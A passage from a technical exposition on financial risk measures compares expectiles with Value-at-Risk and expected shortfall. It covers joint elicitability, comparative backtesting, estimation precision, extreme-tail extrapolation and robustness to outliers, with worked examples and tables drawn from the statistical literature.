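Ranking was supposed to be where expectiles had the clear advantage over ES. In 2016 Fissler and Ziegel removed most of it by proving that VaR and ES together are elicitable. One of the scores in their family, for a VaR forecast v and a positive ES forecast s, is

S = R/s + ln s, with R as defined above.

For any given s, the expected score is lowest when the expected value of R is lowest, which happens when v is the true VaR. The expected value of R is then ES, which leaves ES/s + ln s to minimize over s. Its derivative, −ES/s² + 1/s, is zero only at s = ES.

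The pair (VaR, ES) satisfies Osband's condition, although ES alone does not. If two distributions have the same VaR and the same ES, every mixture of them does too. The two losses in the earlier counterexample have the same ES, but their VaRs are 1 and 0, so the condition does not apply to them when VaR and ES are considered together.

Acerbi and Szekely proposed a joint score for VaR and ES in 2014, but it works only if ES stays below a chosen multiple of VaR. Fissler and Ziegel's scores work without this limit. A bank that calculates ES already has the VaR at the same level, so reporting both takes almost no extra work.

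Still, a joint score judges the pair and not the ES forecast. For the ten equally likely losses from 1 to 10 at level 0.9, VaR is 9 and ES is 10:

| VaR forecast | ES forecast | Expected R | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 3.303 |
| 9 | 12 | 10 | 3.318 |
| 8 | 10 | 11 | 3.403 |

The forecaster in the last row gets ES exactly right but VaR wrong, and so scores worse than one who overstates ES by 20%. If only ES determines the capital, that ranking is wrong. Expectiles avoid this problem because they can be scored alone. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than the one they appeared to have in 2013, when they looked like the only coherent risk measure whose forecasts could be compared.

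### Comparative backtests

Once scores were available for all three measures, Fissler and colleagues proposed comparing each bank's model with a standard one, and Nolde and Ziegel worked out the details. The supervisor scores both models on the same days, averages the differences and divides that average by its standard error. The bank's model is in the green zone if it is significantly better than the standard model, the red zone if it is significantly worse, and the yellow zone otherwise. A supervisor who accepts only green puts the burden of proof on the bank, much as a drug maker must show in a trial that a new medicine works.

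Fissler and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simulation in which each day's return has a variance of 1 around a mean that varies from day to day. They compare an informed model, which uses the day's mean, with a crude model that uses only the long-run distribution, which has a variance of 2. Over 250 days, they test each as the bank's model, with the other as the standard.

| Test | Informed model green | Crude model green | Crude model red |
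|---|---|---|---|
| Count of 99% VaR violations | 89.35% | 89.33% | 0% |
| Test of the tail for 97.5% ES | 93.62% | 93.80% | 0.02% |
| Comparative, 99% VaR | 88.23% | 0% | 88.23% |
| Comparative, 97.5% VaR and ES | 87.22% | 0% | 87.22% |

The traditional tests cannot distinguish between the models, because both are correct given the information they use. Yet the crude model requires a VaR of 3.29 every day, while the other model's VaR averages 2.33 and rises when the risk is greater. The simulation makes the comparative tests look more decisive than they would be in practice, since one model is perfect and the other uses far less information. Real competing models would differ less, and more of the results would be yellow.

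Comparative backtests also need a benchmark. The Basel standardised approach was not designed to forecast the next day's VaR or ES, so supervisors would first have to agree on a benchmark model that does. Nolde and Ziegel recommend comparative backtests as a supplement to the traditional ones, which seems right, because a model can beat a poor benchmark and still be inadequate.

### When consistent scores disagree

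Even with an elicitable measure and an agreed benchmark, which forecast does better can depend on the score. At level 0.9, a forecast of 9 for the ten losses beat a forecast of 7 under the score built from x², but lost to it under the score built from x³. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* explains this by showing that every consistent score for an expectile is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. If θ lies between the forecast and the loss, the elementary score is the distance from θ to the loss, multiplied by τ if the loss is above θ and by 1 − τ if it is below. For any other θ, the elementary score is zero.

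One can think of the threshold θ as the cost of an investment that somebody accepts or rejects according to the forecast. The true expectile is 7.97, so a forecast of 7 leads to the wrong decision only for thresholds between 7 and 7.97, and a forecast of 9 only for those between 7.97 and 9. The score built from x² weights all thresholds equally, while the one built from x³ weights them in proportion to θ. The x³ score therefore penalizes mistakes at higher thresholds more, which reverses the ranking of the two forecasts. Quantile scores have the same structure, except that the penalty for a wrong decision is fixed, however far the outcome is from θ.

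Every consistent score ranks the better-informed forecaster first if both forecasters make perfect use of their information and one knows everything the other knows. Real forecasters misread their data and often know different things, so these scores can disagree. If one bank model tracks daily volatility closely and another is better at predicting rare credit losses, a score that emphasises low thresholds may rank the first model higher, while a score that emphasises high thresholds may rank the second higher.

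To check whether one forecast beats another under every consistent score, one can plot the average elementary score of each against θ. If one curve is never above the other, the choice of consistent score does not affect the ranking. Nolde and Ziegel note that this almost never happened in the data examples of *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. It does sometimes happen, though. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) turns the comparison into a formal test and applies it to daily VaR forecasts for the S&P 500. Models that forecast the quantile directly from its own past values did better than two benchmarks under every consistent score.

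In the remaining cases a supervisor has to pick a score, and should do so before seeing the results, or each bank will argue for the score under which its own model ranks best. The ranking should at least not depend on the currency unit. The joint score above meets this requirement, since switching from euros to cents adds the same constant to every score. But many other scores meet it too, and the joint family for VaR and ES has two functions to choose, while the expectile family has one. Consistency cannot settle which thresholds matter most, because that depends on which mistakes the supervisor most wants banks to avoid.

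## How precisely each measure can be estimated

A consistent score can be used to estimate a risk measure as well as to rank forecasts. The estimate is the number that would have had the lowest average score over past losses. For a quantile, this means sorting the losses and taking the one at the required rank. An expectile takes more work because it is a weighted average whose weights depend on which losses lie above the expectile itself, so the weights aren't known in advance.

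The usual way to compute an expectile is repeated weighted least squares, which starts with a guess, takes the weighted average that the guess implies, and uses the result as the next guess. For the ten equally likely losses from 1 to 10 at level 0.9, the first guess can be the mean, 5.5. The losses from 6 to 10 lie above it and count nine times, while the others count once, so the weighted average is (9 × 40 + 15)/(9 × 5 + 5) = 7.5. Only 8, 9 and 10 lie above 7.5, and the next average is 7.97, the expectile found earlier. The same three losses lie above 7.97, so the weights don't change and the calculation stops.

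### When distances improve the estimate

A sample quantile uses only whether each loss lies above or below it, while a sample expectile also uses how far away each loss is. Daouia, Girard and Stupfler (2015) write in *Assessing coherent Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall with extreme expectiles* that this makes expectiles more efficient but less robust to outliers. They add that an expectile's standard error is easier to obtain, because a quantile's depends on the density of losses at the quantile, which is hard to estimate.

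The efficiency gained by using distances depends on the tail of the loss distribution, as the median and the mean show. For normal losses, the variance of the sample median is 57% larger than that of the sample mean, so using distances improves precision. For losses that follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the variance of the sample mean is 62% larger than that of the sample median, because a few very large losses strongly affect the mean.

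The same thing happens at high levels. Suppose there are n independent losses with a Pareto-like tail of index ξ. Daouia and Stupfler give the large-sample variance of the relative error, which is the error divided by the true value. Multiplied by n(1 − τ), the number of losses expected beyond the quantile, it is

ξ² for the quantile, and 2ξ³/(1 − 2ξ) for the expectile.

The second formula follows from the balance condition E[g(L − e)] = 0, where g multiplies shortages by τ and surpluses by 1 − τ. The variance of the estimate is E[g(L − e)²], divided by n and by the square of the rate at which E[g(L − e)] falls as e rises. Far out in the tail, E[g(L − e)²] is about (1 − τ)e² × 2ξ/(1 − 2ξ), and the rate is about (1 − τ)/ξ. Dividing the first by the square of the second gives the formula. It applies only when ξ is below 1/2, because the factor 1 − 2ξ comes from the expected squared shortage,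 which becomes infinite as ξ reaches 1/2.

The expectile's variance is therefore 2ξ/(1 − 2ξ) times the quantile's. The expectile has the smaller variance when ξ is below 1/4. For share returns, where ξ is roughly 1/3, the expectile has about twice the variance of the quantile at the same level.

### The same level or the same amount

At the same level, however, the two measures require different amounts of capital. With ξ below 1/2, a high expectile is smaller than the quantile at that level, so more losses lie beyond it and it is easier to estimate. A fairer comparison uses the expectile level that gives the same amount as the quantile. If a share p of losses exceeds that amount, the expectile's 1 − τ must be p × ξ/(1 − ξ). Substituting this into the variance formula changes the ratio of the two variances to

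2(1 − ξ)/(1 − 2ξ),

which is above 2 for every ξ between 0 and 1/2. In the far tail, then, the expectile is never the more precise of the two when both stand for the same amount of capital.

On the same scale, Daouia and Stupfler give the variance of the ES estimate as 2ξ²(1 − ξ)/(1 − 2ξ). But ES reaches a given amount at a lower level than VaR does, so more of the data can be used to estimate it. At ξ = 1/3, ES averages over 3.375 times as many losses as lie beyond the VaR of the same amount. The table shows the limiting variances as multiples of the quantile's.

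| Tail index ξ | Expectile, same level | Expectile, same amount | ES, same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.87 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 4 | 1.19 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |

These limits overstate the expectile's disadvantage at the levels banks use, especially for light tails. The next table therefore gives approximate standard errors computed from the exact distributions, for a sample of 1,000 independent losses (about four years of trading days). The last row uses, for each distribution, the level at which the expectile equals the 99% VaR.

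| Measure | Normal: value | Standard error | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom: value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.12 | 4.54 | 0.53 |
| ES at 0.99 | 2.67 | 0.15 | 7.00 | 1.53 |
| ES at 0.975 | 2.34 | 0.10 | 5.04 | 0.72 |
| Expectile at 0.99 | 1.72 | 0.07 | 3.63 | 0.61 |
| Expectile matched to VaR | 2.33 | 0.13 | 4.54 | 1.00 |

For normal losses, the matched expectile is only slightly less precise than VaR. For the heavier tail, its standard error is nearly twice that of VaR and about 39% larger than that of the 97.5% ES. Emmer and colleagues point out in favour of ES that, with 100,000 simulated losses, an ES estimate at level 0.99 uses the largest 1,000, while a VaR estimate depends on the few near the 99,000th smallest. The extra data help when the tail is light, but when it is heavy, the largest few of those 1,000 losses dominate the average.

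### From early forecasting models to cryptocurrencies

The first forecasting models based on expectiles used them to estimate other measures. In *Estimating value at risk and expected shortfall using expectiles* (2008), James Taylor proposed models in which each day's expectile depends on its own past values and on recent returns. An expectile at a suitable level is used as the VaR forecast, and ES is then calculated from the relation given earlier between VaR, ES and the matching expectile level. This was attractive because one regression could produce both forecasts at a time when nobody had a score for ES. Kuan and colleagues extended these models in 2009, letting gains and losses of the same size affect the next day's expectile differently.

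Taylor's method needs a level τ that matches the chosen quantile level, and the matching τ can change with the shape of the distribution. His 2022 paper lets the omega ratio vary over time.

Fernandes and colleagues estimate volatility separately from the shape of the return distribution. They estimate each day's volatility with a model in which losses can raise volatility more than gains do. They then divide each return by that day's estimated volatility and compute the expectile of these scaled returns. To forecast tomorrow's expectile, they multiply the expectile of the scaled returns by tomorrow's forecast volatility. Their formula for the standard error includes the error from estimating volatility. Earlier work on such expectiles at fixed levels had left this error out.

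They applied the method to Bitcoin, Ether, Binance Coin and the euro, all priced in dollars, re-estimating the model on windows of 1,000 days. At the 0.99 level, the intervals for VaR were 11.4% to 50.9% wider than those for the expectile, and the intervals for ES were 122.1% to 183.9% wider. They conclude that expectiles are a more robust measure of tail risk in these markets than VaR and ES.

Most of that advantage comes from using the same level for all three measures. The table of standard errors above shows similar gaps without any cryptocurrency data. If losses are normal, the interval at level 0.99 is 71% wider for VaR than for the expectile, and 110% wider for ES. The 0.99-expectile is also a weaker requirement than VaR at the same level. Bitcoin's losses exceeded the expectile on 36 of 1,921 days and VaR on 20.

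Fernandes and colleagues also report a comparison with similar capital requirements, using VaR at 0.99, ES at 0.975 and the expectile equal to the VaR. The average interval widths, in percentage points of daily change, are:

| Currency | VaR | ES | Expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance Coin | 7.86 | 6.33 | 7.21 |
| Bitcoin | 4.50 | 5.79 | 7.64 |
| Ether | 6.86 | 6.88 | 8.38 |
| Euro | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

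The expectile's intervals are now 14% to 32% wider than those for ES in all four cases. They are 22% to 70% wider than those for VaR in three cases and 8% narrower in the fourth, Binance Coin. In the simulations with similar capital requirements, the intervals had about the same width with 500 observations, and the expectile's were 20% to 25% wider in larger samples. So the data do not support the claim that expectiles are easier to estimate, at least for a supervisor who wants to keep capital at its present level.

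### Estimating beyond the data

A bank or insurer may also want a measure at a level so high that few or no past losses lie beyond it. Because the sample alone is then of little use, statisticians extrapolate by assuming a Pareto-like tail. They estimate the measure at a lower level, such as 0.95, and multiply it by a factor that depends on the tail index ξ. The factor for going from 0.95 to 0.999 is 50 to the power ξ, which is 3.7 if ξ is 1/3 and 4.8 if ξ is 0.4, so a modest error in ξ changes the estimate by about 30%.

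There are two ways to estimate the starting value. The direct method computes the sample expectile. The indirect method multiplies the sample quantile by the limiting ratio of expectile to quantile in a heavy tail, which is calculated from an estimate of ξ. Daouia and Stupfler show that the indirect method has the lower variance when ξ is above about 0.262, and it still works when ξ is between 1/2 and 1. Unlike sample expectiles, however, its estimates are not guaranteed to be subadditive. In simulations, the indirect method performs better for losses that are never negative, and the direct method performs better for trading results, which can be gains or losses.

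Daouia and Stupfler applied both methods to four data sets: the storm losses in China, the tornado losses in the United States, and weekly losses from July 2000 to June 2010 on a US market index and on shares of AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008. They chose the level 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.994 for the 166 storms and 0.998 for the 522 weeks. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

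| Data | ξ | Quantile | Expectile, direct | Expectile, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China storms, billion dollars | 0.71 | 12.38 (1.77 to 22.99) | 15.85 | 18.34 (2.62 to 34.05) |
| US tornadoes, billion dollars | 0.57 | 1.47 (0.42 to 2.51) | 2.92 | 1.73 (0.50 to 2.97) |
| AIG, logarithmic loss | 0.56 | 0.59 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.71 | 0.68 (0.32 to 1.04) |
| US market index, logarithmic loss | 0.39 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.12) | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) |

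The expectile exceeds the quantile in the first three rows and falls below it in the last, as the theory predicts when ξ is above 1/2 and below 1/2 respectively. This only weakly supports the theory, because the indirect method builds that ordering in. The true ξ may also not exceed 1/2 in the first three cases. The storm estimates use only the worst 11% of the records, or about 18 storms. The standard error of ξ is roughly ξ divided by the square root of the number of losses used, so none of the three estimates is more than about 1.3 standard errors above 1/2.

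The intervals for the storms are so wide that the choice between the two measures hardly matters. The interval for the quantile runs from 1.8 to 23 billion dollars, so an insurer needs more data whichever measure it prefers.

### Bias and intervals that are too narrow

For the storms, the upper end of the interval is 86% above the estimate for both the quantile and the indirect expectile. The relative widths are equal because the formula for these intervals includes only the error in ξ, which dominates in the limit as the extrapolation extends further. Other errors also matter in real samples. With ξ = 0.4 and an extrapolation from 0.95 to 0.999, the error in the direct starting value adds about a quarter to the variance, even before accounting for its correlation with the error in ξ.

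The estimates are also biased. In simulations of 1,000 losses from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, Daouia, Girard and Stupfler found that the direct estimate of the 0.9994-expectile was on average 21% too high, and the indirect one 26% too high. With 100 losses and a level of 0.995, the direct estimate was on average 49% too high, and the indirect one was so unstable that its root mean squared error was 48 times the true value. These figures understate the errors to expect in practice, because Daouia and colleagues used the number of tail losses that worked best in each simulation, which an analyst with real data cannot know.

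Several papers have since tried to fix this. In *Joint inference on extreme expectiles for multivariate heavy-tailed distributions*, Padoan and Stupfler noticed that the standard intervals reflected the real uncertainty poorly, and proposed corrected ones based on simulations of particular models. In *On automatic bias reduction for extreme expectile estimation* (2022), Girard, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve removed much of the bias, but their estimates still lacked reliable intervals.

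Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023), in *Bias-reduced and variance-corrected asymptotic Gaussian inference about extreme expectiles*, went back through the proofs to find where the approximations went wrong. They identified three sources of error:

- The limiting ratio of expectile to quantile leaves out smaller terms that still matter at realistic levels.
- The standard formula ignores correlations between the estimate of ξ and the starting value.
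- The proofs treat curved functions as straight lines, which distorts the variance.

In their simulations, correcting all three brought the intervals' coverage close to 95%, even for moderately large samples. ES has similar problems, and Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve derived corrected intervals for it in *Corrected inference about the extreme* (2024).

Those corrections assume independent losses, but large market losses tend to cluster. *Tail risk inference via expectiles in heavy-tailed time series* (2020) shows that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + 2S, where S is the sum, over all later days, of the chance that an extreme loss today is followed by another on that day. If an extreme loss has a 25% chance of being followed by another the next day and no effect after that, the variance rises by half.

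Expectiles are no easier to estimate when losses have a fixed upper limit. *Extreme expectile estimation for short-tailed data* finds that the bias from approximating expectiles by quantiles disappears more slowly for these losses than for heavy-tailed ones.

### Whether a risk measure should resist outliers

In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) asked how much adding a single observation to the data changes a risk estimate. They found a conflict between subadditivity and robustness.

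Law-invariant coherent measures are not robust because the weights they give to past losses never decrease as the losses get worse. With n past losses, the worst one must have a weight of at least 1/n, so raising that loss far enough can make the estimate arbitrarily large. VaR avoids this problem because it gives the worst loss no weight unless the level is extremely high. Averaging only the quantiles between, say, 0.975 and 0.995 would make ES robust, but the weights would then drop to zero for the worst losses and the measure would no longer be coherent.

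Expectiles at the levels used to set capital are especially sensitive to a single extreme loss. Suppose a bank has 250 daily results. The worst is a loss of 5, and the other 249 are all below 3 and add up to zero. At odds of 687.5 to 1, which match the 99% VaR of a normal loss, the expectile is 3.67. If a clerk enters the loss of 5 as 50, the expectile rises to 36.7. The 97.5% ES rises by only 7.2, because it averages the worst 6.25 days, and the 99% VaR does not change.

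Emmer and colleagues reply that large values in finance and insurance are usually facts, not mistakes. Insurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones. Regulators turned to ES because VaR ignores the size of such losses, so it makes little sense to object that ES responds to them. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) goes further and shows that robust measures always allow pathological positions it calls "Good Deals". For example, a bank that receives 1 for covering a loss of 100 that has a 4% probability has a VaR of −1 at level 0.95, as if it had made a safe profit.

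The reply is convincing on which measure to choose, because a supervisor can require banks to check their largest entries, whereas a measure that ignores large losses cannot recover the information afterwards. But estimates can be unstable even when the data are correct. A real loss of 50 is still only one observation, so it gives little information about how often such losses occur. The bank's capital would jump when the loss entered the 250-day record and drop sharply a year later when it left, although the underlying risk might not have changed. The method of estimation also matters. Cont and colleagues found that ES calculated directly from past losses is much more sensitive than ES from a fitted normal or Laplace distribution. Fitting a distribution would steady an expectile too, but the estimate would then depend on the chosen model.

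### Small errors throughout the distribution

Emmer and colleagues prefer a definition of robustness that concerns small measurement errors. The Wasserstein distance between two loss distributions is the smallest average amount by which one must move the losses to turn one distribution into the other. Rounding every loss by at most 0.01, for example, gives a distance of at most 0.01. Bellini and colleagues proved that, at levels of 1/2 and above, the expectiles of two distributions differ by at most

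τ/(1 − τ) × the Wasserstein distance between them.

The expectile satisfies a Lipschitz bound, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution, so it cannot jump when the distribution changes slightly. This multiplier is 1.5 at level 0.6, 99 at level 0.99, and 687.5 at the level that matches a normal 99% VaR. For ES the multiplier is 1/(1 − α), or 40 at level 0.975, because no scenario in its dual form multiplies a probability by more than that.

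The difference between two expectiles can come close to the bound that the large multiplier gives. If one position never loses anything and another loses 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1. At odds of 687.5 to 1, the expectile of the first is 0 and that of the second is 64.3, so they differ by almost the 68.75 that the bound allows. A risk manager who overlooked this rare loss would therefore underestimate the expectile by 64.3, even though the expectile is continuous.

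The bound is more useful at moderate levels. For example, the 95% VaR of a bond jumps when its default probability passes 5%, so an analyst who estimates that probability at 4.9% instead of 5.1% gets a VaR of 0 instead of 100. The same error lowers the 0.95-expectile only from 50.5 to 49.5.
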